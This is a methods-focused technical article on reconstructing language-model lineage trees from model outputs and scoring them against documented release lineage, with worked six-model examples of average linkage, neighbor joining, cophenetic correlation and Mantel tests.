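# Scoring Behavioral Trees of Language Models Against Documented Release Lineage

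## How a tree of models is built from their behavior

A behavioral tree is a branching diagram of language models in which models with similar outputs sit on nearby branches. Researchers build it using only the text the models produce, without their weights (the numbers set during training) or information from their developers. The method assumes that a model will answer similarly to the models it descends from. Researchers can check this for many models because the developers have stated which earlier models they built them from.

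One language model descends from another mostly through further training. A developer first trains a network to predict text, using a very large body of text, to produce a base model. *What can language models tell us about language?* (Futrell, 2026) defines a base model as one that has had no fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning (training that rewards some answers over others). A fine-tune is made by training an existing model further, usually on far less data and for a narrower purpose, such as conversation or mathematics. Fine-tunes can themselves be fine-tuned, and if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the hardware can fine-tune it.

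A developer's release series is a looser grouping. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, treat five of OpenAI's GPT models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.2 in 2025, as one family. These models share a developer and a name, and presumably much of their data and method, but a shared name is not evidence that one model's weights were used in the next.

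Recovering a model's lineage from its outputs is useful because the documentation is thin. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024), which brought tree-building methods from genetics to language models, counted a few hundred new models a day on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing them, and found that training details were public for only a small minority. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives two practical reasons to trace lineage. A backdoor (a hidden behavior set off by a trigger) can pass from one model to another, and a parent model's license can restrict what people may do with its fine-tunes.

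The problem is worse for models that customers reach only over the internet. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, distinguishes a checkpoint, which is a particular set of weights, from an endpoint, which is one route by which a company serves what it claims is that checkpoint. A customer sends a name and receives text, with no proof that the named model wrote it. One endpoint in Bruckner's survey carried a vendor's own flagship brand, yet its answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Bruckner presents this as a measurement and does not allege fraud. Nobody outside the vendor could have compared the weights, so the only available evidence was the answers.

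### From prompts to a distance for every pair

The first step is to choose prompts that show some models to be more alike than others. Yax and colleagues give the example of "May the force be with", which every model will finish the same way, making all models look identical. Prompts that every model finishes differently are just as useless, because all pairs then look equally far apart. To avoid both problems, they took lines from recent sets of math and coding problems and cut each off at a random point between the 20th and the 100th character. Bruckner used trivial requests with one-word answers (a random number from 1 to 100, a favorite color, a coin flip), ten in each of four languages. Qiao and colleagues used 10,000 questions from 13 public benchmarks.

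The choice of prompts may matter less than one might expect. When Wu and colleagues replaced their 600 benchmark questions with strings of random words, their method distinguished related pairs of models from unrelated ones about as well as before, with 95% accuracy against 92%, a difference within the noise. Their method compares the meaning of whole answers, so the result may not hold for methods that use only a single word.

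The next step is to collect the answers. A language model usually draws its output at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. One remedy is to repeat each prompt and record how often each answer appears. Bruckner asked 30 times per prompt (15 for the expensive models), and Yax and colleagues settled on 32 times for each of 128 prompts, or 4,096 short queries per model. Qiao and colleagues asked only once per prompt and accept that their distances contain some of this randomness.

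Chat services add their own text to a user's prompt, so two models given the same prompt may be completing different inputs. Yax and colleagues therefore kept models behind chat interfaces separate from those they could prompt directly. Some models also carry out hidden reasoning before they answer. Bruckner excluded these on the grounds that mixing them with the rest could produce clusters that reflect how the answers were produced rather than lineage.

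From the answers one computes a distance for each pair of models. With short answers one can compare frequencies directly, and Bruckner does so with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are two models' answer distributions for one prompt and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x)),

where the sums run over all answers x. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Take a coin flip where one model always answers heads and the other splits evenly between heads and tails. The average has heads at 75%, and the divergence comes to about 0.31. Averaging over all prompts gives the distance between the two models.

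Longer answers rarely match word for word, so they have to be compared differently. Qiao and colleagues pass every answer through an embedding model, a network that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They measure the distance between two models' lists for each prompt and average it over the 10,000 prompts. Wu and colleagues also use embeddings, but join all of a model's lists and compress the result into one short list before measuring distances. Yax and colleagues use a distance from population genetics, based on how often two models continue a prompt in the same way.

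Every formula produces a distance matrix, a table with one number for each pair of models. Building a tree from this table can lose information about the models but cannot add any.

### Average linkage

Six invented models are enough to follow the rest by hand. A and B are base models, A1 and A2 are fine-tunes of A, and B1 and B2 are fine-tunes of B. Their distances are these:

| | A | A1 | A2 | B | B1 | B2 |
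|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| A1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| A2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| B1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| B2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

B2 comes from B, but further training has left it slightly closer to the A models than to B. Bruckner found a similar case, an NVIDIA model with documented Llama ancestry whose answers are closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

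Average linkage, which biologists know as UPGMA, starts with every model in a group of its own. It joins the two closest groups, recomputes the distances, and repeats until one group remains. The distance between two groups is the plain average over all pairs that take one model from each. The average at which two groups join is the height of that join. (Some programs draw it at half that value, which changes nothing about the order.)

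The smallest distance in the table is the 2 between A1 and A2, so they join first, at height 2. B and B1 join next, at height 3. A is at an average distance of 4 from A1 and A2, so it joins them at height 4. This leaves three groups: the three A models, the pair of B and B1, and B2 alone. B2 is on average 6 from the A models and 7 from the pair, so it joins the A models at height 6. B and B1 join the other four models last. Of the eight distances between these two groups, six are 10 and two are 7, so the height is 74/8 = 9.25.

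```
A1 --------+
           +-------+
A2 --------+       |
                   +-------+
A  ----------------+       |
                           +------------+
B2 ------------------------+            |


+-- root
B  ------------+                        |
               +------------------------+
B1 ------------+
   0       2   3   4       6            9.25
```

Most of this tree is right, but it places B2 in the wrong family. A reader who didn't already know the six models would have no reason to doubt that placement and would accept it.

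### Neighbor joining and the position of the root

Average linkage places every model in the drawing at the same distance from the root, where the tree begins. This assumes that behavior changes at the same rate along every branch, and there is little reason to think this is true of language models. Wu and colleagues trained one Llama model further on math problems and measured how far it moved. Ten examples moved it by 0.69 and ten thousand moved it by 0.80, so a thousand times the data added only 0.11 to the distance.

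Neighbor joining drops the assumption and allows branches of different lengths. It does not simply join the closest pair, because a model that has changed little can look close to everything. For each pair i and j it computes

Q(i, j) = (n − 2) · d(i, j) − r(i) − r(j),

where n is the number of items still to place and r(i) is the sum of the distances from i to all the others. The pair with the lowest Q joins at a new node u. Of the distance between i and j, the branch from i to u receives ½ d(i, j) + (r(i) − r(j)) / (2(n − 2)), and the branch from j receives the rest. The node u then replaces i and j in the table, at a distance of ½ (d(i, k) + d(j, k) − d(i, j)) from every other item k, and the procedure starts again.

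For the six models the sums are 34 for A, 32 for A1, A2 and B2, and 40 for B and B1. The pair B–B1 has Q = 4 · 3 − 80 = −68, while A1–A2 has only 4 · 2 − 64 = −56. So B and B1 join first, although A1 and A2 are closer. Their new node lies 5.5 from B2 and 8.5 from each A model. In the second round the node and B2 have the lowest Q, −38 against −35 for A1–A2, and B2 joins the B side. The remaining steps can only go one way, and they give this tree, with the length written on each branch:

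```
 A1                               B
   \ 1                       1.5 /
    o---1---o---2.5---o----4----o
   / 1      |         |      1.5 \
 A2       2 |     1.5 |           B1
            A         B2
```

Adding up the branch lengths between any two models gives exactly the distance in the table. The path from A to B, for example, is 2 + 2.5 + 4 + 1.5 = 10. Mathematicians call such a table additive, and neighbor joining always finds the right tree for an additive table. Measured tables are rarely additive, so the tree is usually an approximation.

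The second tree has no root, so it shows which models branch off next to which, but not where the branching began. Without its root, the average-linkage tree has the same branching, so neighbor joining has not corrected the mistake about B2. In both trees, a single internal branch separates the three A models from the three B models. Average linkage grouped B2 with the A models because it put the root on the branch that leads to B and B1. A root on the branch of length 2.5 would have kept each family together.

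The root may therefore be in the wrong place. Wu and colleagues root their neighbor-joining tree with a common method called midpoint rooting, which puts the root halfway along the longest path between two models. Here the longest paths have length 10, so the root goes at 5. That point is on the branch of length 4, half a unit past where B2 attaches, so B2 is again grouped with the A models. Placing the root more reliably requires information from outside the table, such as release dates. Yax and colleagues had the same problem with five real descendants of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model. Using prompts taken from code, they recovered the correct branching but not the correct root. After that, they drew most of their trees unrooted.

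Neither method can show that one model is the parent of another. In biology, the common ancestors are usually extinct, so the species under study are all at the tips, or leaves, of the tree. But Yax and colleagues point out that their study includes Mistral 7B, the ancestor of OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha. Both algorithms place it at a leaf beside its descendants, just as they place A beside A1 and A2. The tree shows which models are near each other, but readers need other evidence for the direction of descent.

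Qiao and colleagues inspected an average-linkage tree of 32 models and judged that it only partially reflected lineage, with recent models from different developers mixed together. Either algorithm will return a tree for any table of distances, even random numbers, so a plausible-looking tree still needs to be scored. Three scores are commonly used. Cophenetic correlation measures how well the tree fits the distances it was built from. Robinson–Foulds distance measures how much its branches differ from those of a reference tree, which here is the documented lineage in tree form. The adjusted Rand index measures how well its groups match the documented families.

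## What the documented lineage is, and where it is wrong or not a tree

Two of the three scores compare a behavioral tree with the documented lineage, so errors in the documentation affect the scores. Most of the documents are model cards, the pages that describe models on Hugging Face. In a card's base-model field, the uploader can name the model that the new one comes from and label the new one as a fine-tune, an adapter (a small trained add-on to unchanged weights), a quantization (a copy with less precise weights) or a merge (a combination of several models' weights). Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that the field is optional and that no mechanism exists to verify it. An entry can also be missing or wrong by accident, for example because the uploader forgot it or a third party re-uploaded the model.

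Large releases usually also come with a technical report and code, and statements about ancestry are scattered across all of them. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, built a tool in which an AI agent collects these statements and follows them back to earlier models. Deciding which model each statement referred to turned out to be harder than finding the statements. A paper may mention "Olmo 3 32B" where the code points to one specific checkpoint, and telling which of two OLMoE releases is meant can require outside knowledge.

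For commercial models, the developer's public description is often the only source on lineage. Bruckner labeled 165 models by hand from such documentation, using 19 labels. One label, "other", covers 17 models from unrelated vendors.

### How often the base-model field is missing or wrong

*A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected the cards of all 1,817,398 public models on Hugging Face in June 2025 and found a declared parent for 540,838 of them, or 30%. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) had put the share at under 30% a few months earlier. A model trained from scratch has no parent to declare, so a blank parent field isn't necessarily a mistake. To find out how many blanks were mistakes, Chen and colleagues sampled 378 models from the most downloaded tenth of text-generation models and checked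 each by hand.

Of these, 177 declared a parent, and 5 of those declarations were wrong. The other 201 declared none, but 79 of them derived from another model. Google's gemma-2b-it, for example, had no link to its base model. So 97.2% of the declarations were correct (172 of 177), but only 68.5% of the models that should have declared a parent had a correct declaration (172 of 251).

The true coverage is probably lower than 68.5%. The reviewers worked from official documentation and their own expertise, so they could easily have missed a parent that nobody had disclosed. They also looked only at popular models, and there is no comparable check for the rest. Some wrong entries, however, don't harm a reference tree. One converted copy of Qwen3-0.6B is labeled "fine-tune" because Hugging Face has no label for format conversions, but its listed parent is correct.

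Declared parents are therefore fairly safe to use in a reference tree. But a blank parent field doesn't show that a model has no parent. In this sample, that assumption would have been wrong in 79 of 201 cases (39%).

Deletions also break the documented lineage. Chen and colleagues found that users delete about 127 base models in an average week, which leaves 528 later models without a traceable ancestor. Release dates are one way to place the root of a tree, but Hugging Face lacks the true creation dates of its older models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that the site began recording creation dates on March 2, 2022, and that every older model carries that date.

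### What "family" can mean

In the strictest sense, a family is a base model and every model that inherits its weights. Chen and colleagues count 25,184 such families, each starting from a model with no declared parent. Four in five have at most five models, but the largest has 32,554.

A release series can include models that don't inherit weights from one another. Qwen1.5-0.5B, Qwen1.5-1.8B and Qwen2.5-7B share a developer and a name, but each is the root of its own group in the declared records. A study that labels all three "Qwen" groups them by series, which may be sensible but doesn't test whether a method can recover which models inherited weights from which.

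A model's developer and its weights can also place it in different families. For example, the company Deep Cogito trained Cogito v2.1 from a DeepSeek V3 base. Bruckner defines a family by shared ancestry but files Cogito under "other", although the three models closest to it in behavior are all DeepSeek models. Under that label, a method that correctly groups Cogito with DeepSeek by weights is marked wrong.

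Models with no weights in common may share training data. Yax and colleagues found that OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW-1B, which come from three developers, sat close together in their tree. They attribute this to each developer having trained on its own version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Building a reference from shared training data is hard because few uploaders name their data. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) could link only 39,942 of 152,246 models to a named training dataset, even when they counted datasets named on the cards of a model's ancestors.

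Finally, models may share a teacher, meaning a model whose outputs went into their training. Adhikesaven and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3 32B generated preference data (pairs of better and worse answers) for Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Qwen3 32B also served as a judge during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. Grouping by teacher would therefore put the two models together, even though grouping by developer or weights would not.

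Any of these relations could make two models answer alike, so a high score against developer labels is weak evidence that a method detects shared weights.

### Parents, merges and teachers

A reference tree would be easy to draw if every model had one parent and no parent were among the models being compared. Yax and colleagues came close with five Mistral descendants. They chose these five from nine models with disclosed parents because none of the five had descendants in the set, and they left the ancestors to be inferred as branching points.

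Most collections also include the ancestors. Ogawa and colleagues place them at internal nodes, so each model except the root is attached to its actual parent. Average linkage and neighbor joining place every model at a leaf, so one has to move each parent in the reference tree to a leaf beside its children before comparing the trees. This creates a polytomy, a branching point with more than two descendants.

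Polytomies are common in model lineages. IBM's Granite 3.1 has 18 direct descendants in the data of Laufer and colleagues, and the lineage doesn't show which of them should branch off together. Horwitz and colleagues find that 79% of the models in their graph belong to a set of siblings without descendants of their own. A behavioral tree will still divide each such set into pairs, and most of those divisions cannot be checked against the lineage.

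Siblings may look closer to each other than to their parent. Laufer and colleagues found this in the metadata of Hugging Face models, such as licenses, languages and tags. Their explanation is that fine-tuning tends to change models in the same direction. They didn't measure behavior, but the same could happen there if most fine-tunes of a base model teach it to chat. In the six-model example, A1 and A2 are closer to each other than to A, so the tree makes it look as if they had an ancestor that A didn't share.

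Merges are a more serious problem, because a merged model has at least two parents and a tree allows only one. Merges make up just 2.4% of the derived models that Chen and colleagues counted, but each parent adds another line of descent. When they traced every line from first ancestor to last descendant, merging was the most frequent operation in 48.5% of them. One model, BAHAMUTH-PURGED-3.2-1B, had 65 declared parents.

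Horwitz and colleagues record lineage as a directed graph, in which a model can have any number of parents. Laufer and colleagues leave merges out of their similarity analysis to work with a tree, and Ogawa and colleagues exclude them for the same reason. Excluding merges keeps the reference correct but limits the score to the easier cases. Keeping a merge but assigning it only one parent makes the reference partly false. A flat grouping by base model often remains correct, because a merge's parents may share a base. BAHAMUTH, for instance, combines models of the Llama 3.2 series.

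Some evidence suggests that a merge can behave like just one of its parents. Chen and colleagues measured how often eight merged models hallucinated, gave in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training) or followed injected instructions. The rates were seldom near the average of the parents' rates and tended toward one extreme or the other. The sample is small and covers only three kinds of behavior. If the pattern holds more widely, a behavioral tree would place a merge beside one parent without showing its link to the others.

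With distillation, the weights still form a tree, but the tree omits the teacher's influence on the student. If a developer trains B on A's answers to make B2, B2 picks up some of A's behavior while its weights still come from B, so the reference tree places it with B. A behavioral tree that moves B2 toward A then scores lower, even though A did influence B2. Adding A as a second parent of B2 would record that influence, but the lineage would no longer be a tree.

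Hugging Face's four relations don't include distillation, so a reference built from the base-model field will miss it. Adhikesaven and colleagues looked for distillation and other ways one model shapes another. They found 1,060 dependencies behind four releases, in chains of up to eight steps. The developers themselves didn't know about some of them. One chain leads from DR Tulu back to data produced with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Their tool finds only what someone has declared, so these counts are a lower bound.

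### Writing the lineage down for scoring

There are three common ways to encode the lineage of the six example models, and each keeps different information.

A flat grouping has only the two sets {A, A1, A2} and {B, B1, B2}. It omits which model is the parent, so it suits cases where only a label, such as the developer's name, is known. The adjusted Rand index needs a reference in this form.

A tree with polytomies, which is what Robinson–Foulds distance needs, looks like this:

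```
          +--- A
     +----+--- A1
     |    +--- A2
root-+
     |    +--- B
     +----+--- B1
          +--- B2
```

The root is only a drawing convention, since A and B have no common ancestor. Without it, the lineage tree has one internal branch, which separates the A models from the B models. The neighbor-joining tree of the same six models has three internal branches, one of which makes the same division. The other two group A1 with A2, apart from A, and B with B1, apart from B2. We can't confirm or rule out either group from the lineage.

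A table of steps counts the parent–child links between each pair of models. A and A1 are one step apart, and A1 and A2 are two steps apart by way of A. Horwitz and colleagues use a distance of this kind when they estimate a model's benchmark score from the scores of its neighbors. A and B have no path between them, so the table needs a further rule for unrelated pairs. One option is to invent a common parent for the two base models:

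| | A | A1 | A2 | B | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The invented parent makes the unrelated base models A and B as close as the siblings A1 and A2. Another option is to give every unrelated pair the same large distance, say 5 steps. The choice affects the score considerably, even though the models' answers are the same. Across the 15 pairs, the ordinary correlation between steps and behavioral distances is 0.54 with the invented parent and 0.72 with the fixed distance.

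The table can record merges, but they create shortcuts between models. If someone merges A1 and B1 into a new model M, both are one step from M, so the shortest path between A1 and B1 is now two steps, the same as between siblings. Counting only paths that run through a common ancestor avoids this.

### Whether label errors can raise a score

Bruckner writes that noise in the family labels "would depress, not inflate" the results. This assumption is correct on average if the label errors are unrelated to how the models behave.

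Take nearest-neighbor accuracy, the share of models whose closest other model belongs to the same family. Suppose there are two families of equal size, the true accuracy is p, and each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the rest. A model and its neighbor switch between matching and not matching if exactly one of their labels is wrong, which has probability q = 2e(1 − e). The measured accuracy is then on average

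p′ = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q,

which rearranges to

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)² (p − ½).

Label errors pull the measured accuracy toward the 50% expected by chance. If 5% of labels are wrong, a true accuracy of 90% would be measured as about 82%.

The assumption fails when the errors follow behavior. In the six-model example, every model except B2 has its closest neighbor in its own family, so accuracy is 5 out of 6. If a curator wrongly lists B2 as an A model, accuracy rises to 6 out of 6. If the curator instead lists B1 as an A model, accuracy falls to 3 out of 6, because B and B1 are no longer listed in the same family as their closest neighbors either.

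Labels taken from names could easily produce the first kind of mistake, because a developer who trains B2 on A's answers may well mention A in the model's name or card. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) gives some indication of how reliable the names in cards are. A simple program extracted every model name from a card's text, without access to the base-model field, and ranked the names in order of appearance. The correct base model was among them in only 54.3% of 2,055 cases, though it almost always came first when it was there. In the remaining cases, a curator relying on the card's text would have had to guess or leave the model out.

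Labels inferred from behavior are worse, because a parent inferred from a model's outputs can't serve as evidence that a tree built from outputs is correct. Chen and colleagues recommend combining weight comparisons with behavioral testing to recover undeclared parents. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to fill in other missing metadata. Such work may make Hugging Face's records more useful, but future researchers will need to know which entries came from developers and which from an algorithm.

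A milder form of the problem arises when researchers check only the labels that disagree with their tree. Relabeling Cogito as a DeepSeek model would be correct, and it would raise Bruckner's accuracy. But they would never check a model whose wrong label happens to match its neighbor's. Correcting labels this way can raise the score but hardly ever lower it, so curators should fix the labels before they see the tree.

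Labels for closed models can inflate a result even when the labels are correct. Outsiders group GPT or Claude models by name, generally without knowing which of them share weights. If two of these models answer alike only because the developer reused its data and methods, the match still counts as a success. The method has correctly recognized the developer, but anyone who thinks it has traced weights will overestimate it. Bruckner's assumption does hold in the opposite case, where a vendor serves another company's model under its own brand and a correct match counts as an error.

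Leaving out undocumented models doesn't remove the bias either. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) started from widely downloaded models and removed those that had no explicit derivation link or more than 3 billion parameters. The remaining 455 probably have more reliable labels than a random sample, but they are also small, popular models whose makers were willing to name a parent. A method may do better or worse on other models.

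## Cophenetic correlation: whether the tree fits its own distances

In its usual form, cophenetic correlation compares a tree only with its own distance matrix, so errors in the documentation can't affect it.

The cophenetic distance between two models is the height at which the tree first joins them. In the average-linkage tree of the six invented models, A and A1 join at 4, so their cophenetic distance is 4. B and B2 join only at the root, so theirs is 9.25, although the table puts them 7 apart. The score is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of numbers,

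c = Σ (d − d̄)(t − t̄) / √( Σ (d − d̄)² · Σ (t − t̄)² ),

where each sum runs over all pairs of models, d is a pair's original distance, t is its joining height, and d̄ and t̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the heights follow the distances exactly, up to a change of scale.

A tree usually can't reach a correlation of 1 because it has too few heights to match every distance. Six models have 15 distances, but their tree has only five joins and so at most five heights. With 165 models, there are 13,530 distances and 164 joins. In *Cophenetic Distances for a Hierarchical Clustering*, the manual page for the R function that computes these heights, Gentleman warns of their "many ties and restrictions". Gentleman adds that if the correlation is low, a tree is merely "the description of the output of the clustering algorithm". The page's two worked examples, both using average linkage,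 have correlations of 0.99 and 0.77.

Cophenetic correlation goes back to a 1962 paper by the biologists Robert Sokal and F. James Rohlf. Cardona, Mir and colleagues (2013), in *Cophenetic metrics for phylogenetic trees, after Sokal and Rohlf*, describe the original procedure as a way to compare two trees of the same set of species. Sokal and Rohlf divided the range of depths in each tree into equal, numbered intervals. They gave every pair of species the number of the interval in which its branches met and correlated the numbers from the two trees. *mdendro* (2023), which describes a clustering package for R, cites the same paper for the correlation between a tree and its input distances.

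### Why a tree with a mistake scores 0.94

For the six models, the 15 pairs fall into six groups:

| Pairs | Number | Distance | Joining height |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1–A2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B–B1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A with A1, A2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B2 with A, A1, A2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| B2 with B, B1 | 2 | 7 | 9.25 |
| B, B1 with A, A1, A2 | 6 | 10 | 9.25 |

The distances and the heights both average 7. The squared deviations from that average add up to 116 for the distances and 102.5 for the heights, and the products of the paired deviations add up to 102.5. The cophenetic correlation is therefore 102.5 / √(116 · 102.5) = 0.94.

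The number 102.5 appears twice because average linkage sets each joining height to the mean of the distances it replaces. With this linkage, c² is the share of the variation in the distances that the heights reproduce, here 88%. This also means c can't be negative, so even a meaningless tree should be expected to score above 0. For example, a tree of three models at distances 1, 2 and 3 from one another scores 0.87, no matter which pair has which distance.

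Placing B2 with the A models barely lowers the cophenetic correlation, because B2 is closer to them than to B in the measured distances, and the tree reproduces that correctly. The placement is wrong about ancestry, which the formula doesn't use.

Moving B2 to its documented family would lower the score to 0.85. In the resulting tree, which has both families right, B2 joins B and B1 at 7, the mean of its distances to them, and the two families join at 8.67, the mean of the nine distances between their members. Choosing the tree with the higher cophenetic correlation would therefore mean choosing the one that misplaces B2.

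### A second use under the same name

The same formula can compare the tree with the documented lineage if d is a documented distance instead of a behavioral one. The simplest coding sets d to 1 for two models in the same family and 2 for two models in different families. (Any two numbers give the same correlation, as long as the larger one goes to different families.) In the average-linkage tree, the six same-family pairs join at an average height of 5.25 and the nine other pairs at 8.17. The correlation between joining height and d across all 15 pairs is 0.55.

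| | Correlation with behavioral distances | Correlation with family labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average-linkage tree, B2 with the A models | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Tree with B2 moved to the B models | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Even the second tree's correlation with the labels is below 1. A correlation of 1 would require all same-family pairs to join at one height and all other pairs at a single greater height, so the tree could not show differences within a family.

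A finer coding of the lineage changes the result again. With the table of parent–child steps and an invented common parent for A and B, the average-linkage tree scores 0.41. If all unrelated models are set five steps apart, it scores 0.55. The original distances, compared directly with the family labels, correlate at 0.73, so some of their agreement with lineage was lost when average linkage turned them into a tree.

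Biologists use "cophenetic correlation" both for a tree's fit to its own data and for comparisons with a separate tree or a known answer. *Proteomic similarity of the Littorinid snails in the evolutionary context* reports a cophenetic correlation between a tree of snail species built from their proteins and another built from gene sequences. *Array Comparative Genomic Hybridizations* introduces the score as a measure of how well a tree fits the data used to create it, but then correlates the known tree behind a simulation with distances estimated from the simulated data, which tests whether the method recovers the true relationships.

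A reader who sees only "cophenetic correlation 0.9" can't tell whether the tree agrees with the distances it was built from or with the documented lineage. A report must therefore state which comparison was made and, if it was with the lineage, how the lineage was coded. Bruckner's correlation of 0.886 for a tree of 165 models, for instance, measures agreement with the distances the tree was built from.

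"Cophenetic distance" can also mean a distance between two whole trees, as in *Computing generalized cophenetic distances under all Lp norms*, where 0 means that the trees are identical. Cardona and colleagues define the values used to compute it by measuring from the root downwards, so close relatives have large values. Correlating those values with ordinary distances would reverse the sign of the correlation.

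### Pairs that share a model

A correlation of 0.55 over 15 pairs is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests, because they come from only six models and each model appears in five of them. If B2 had been trained slightly differently, its five distances would have changed together. A textbook significance test assumes 15 independent observations and would put the probability of a correlation this high by chance at about 0.02.

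The Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel published in 1967, avoids this assumption. It leaves one table as it is and shuffles the model names in the other, so that each model's whole row and column move together. One recomputes the correlation after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the real one. Every shuffled table keeps the dependence between pairs that share a model, so the p-value accounts for that dependence.

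The six models are few enough to check every case. There are 720 ways to assign the names, but only ten ways to divide six models into two families of three. The documented division gives the highest correlation of the ten, and the second highest, 0.34, comes from swapping A and B2. The p-value is therefore 1 in 10. It can't be lower, because the documented division is always one of the ten, so a study this small can't reach the customary 0.05 with these labels, however good its tree. With dozens of models there are far too many shuffles to list, so researchers draw a few thousand at random.

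A small p-value rules out only the possibility that the labels are unrelated to behavior. To test for shared weights rather than a shared developer, a stricter test would shuffle names only among models from the same developer. This works only if that developer has released models built on several base models.

The Mantel test isn't suited to the first use. The heights come from the same distances they are compared with, so shuffling the names almost always lowers the correlation, and nearly any tree would appear significant. A fair comparison would randomize the distances and build a new tree each time. *A simple permutation test for clusteredness* addresses a closely related question, whether a set of objects is more clustered than expected by chance. The choice of random trees also matters. In the simulations in *Simulation of Random Dendrograms and Comparison Tests*, the significance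 of a comparison between trees depended greatly on which property was compared.

### How linkage and outliers raise the score

Average linkage is one of several rules for measuring the distance between two groups. Single linkage takes the smallest distance between a member of one and a member of the other, and complete linkage takes the largest. Weighted linkage also averages, but when two groups merge it gives them equal weight, even if one has many more members.

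On the six models, all four linkage rules produce the same branching, with B2 in the wrong family, and differ only in the heights of the joins. The last join is at 7 under single linkage, 8.5 under weighted, 9.25 under average and 10 under complete. The cophenetic correlation is 0.91 for single linkage and about 0.94 for the other three, so a tree can score higher without any change in its branching.

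*Versatile linkage* (2019) found, as earlier authors had, that unweighted rules generally score higher than weighted ones. It also found that one rule, which produces almost flat trees, scores close to 0. A score therefore depends partly on the choice of rule.

Researchers often choose the linkage rule with the highest score. *A Data Mining Approach for Detecting Collusion in Unproctored Online Exams* (2023) compared three rules and continued with average linkage, which scored slightly higher than single linkage. *Hierarchical topological clustering* (2026) selected weighted linkage for gene-activity data for the same reason. This is reasonable if the aim is to summarize the distances. But the best of several scores can't be lower than the score of a rule fixed in advance from among them, so a report should state how many rules its author tried. The tree that fits the distances best may also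 have the families wrong, as the six models show.

A single distant model can raise the score much more. In the example, adding a seventh model, Z, at a distance of 20 from each of the others, twice the largest original distance, raises the correlation from 0.94 to 0.99. Z joins the tree last, at height 20, and nothing changes among the other six. Even a tree that joined all six at a single height of 7, and so contained no information about their relationships, would score 0.93 once Z was included. This is because the six pairs with Z account for most of the variation, and any tree that sets Z apart fits those pairs well.

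If Z is a family of its own, the correlation with family labels stays at 0.55. The second use is therefore less sensitive to Z in this example, though a different outlier could still change the correlation.

Real collections contain such models. In Qiao and colleagues' data, GPT-2 is on average 88.5 from the other 31 models, while the closest pair is 6.8 apart. Reporting the score both with and without GPT-2 would be easy, and the score without it would be more informative about the modern models.

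*A general anomaly detection framework for fleet-based condition monitoring of machines* (2019) uses this effect in engineering, treating a high cophenetic correlation as a sign that a fleet of machines falls into at least two clusters and a low one as a sign of a single cluster. In a tree of models, though, two clusters could be one odd model and everything else. *Statistical analysis of a hierarchical clustering algorithm with outliers* (2022) gives an example in which single linkage separated two groups perfectly until one outlier was added. It then put the outlier in one group and all the other points in the second.

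### Whether any tree could fit

A low score can mean either that the distances don't resemble a tree at all or that they fit a kind of tree the linkage rule can't produce. The four-point condition distinguishes between these causes because it tests the distance matrix before anyone builds a tree.

Take any four models and divide them into two pairs, which can be done in three ways. For each way, add the distances within the two pairs. If the distances come from a tree with branch lengths, the two largest sums are equal. For A, A1, B and B2 the sums are

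- A–A1 plus B–B2: 4 + 7 = 11
- A–B plus A1–B2: 10 + 6 = 16
- A–B2 plus A1–B: 6 + 10 = 16

The two larger sums are equal because every path in them crosses the internal branch between the A models and the B models. Neither path in the first sum crosses it. Half the difference, 2.5, is the length of that branch in the neighbor-joining tree.

Qiao and colleagues define the defect of four models as half the difference between the largest and second-largest sums. If A1 and B were 12 apart instead of 10, the last sum would be 18 and the defect would be 1. If the defect is 0 for every set of four models, the table is additive, meaning some tree reproduces its distances exactly. The six-model table is additive, and the path lengths in its neighbor-joining tree have a correlation of 1 with its distances.

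Average linkage reaches only 0.94 on the same table because it adds the assumption that all models change at the same rate, which puts every leaf equally far from the root. In such a tree, the two largest distances among any three models must be equal. The distances among A, B and B2 are 10, 7 and 6, so no tree of this kind can fit them exactly.

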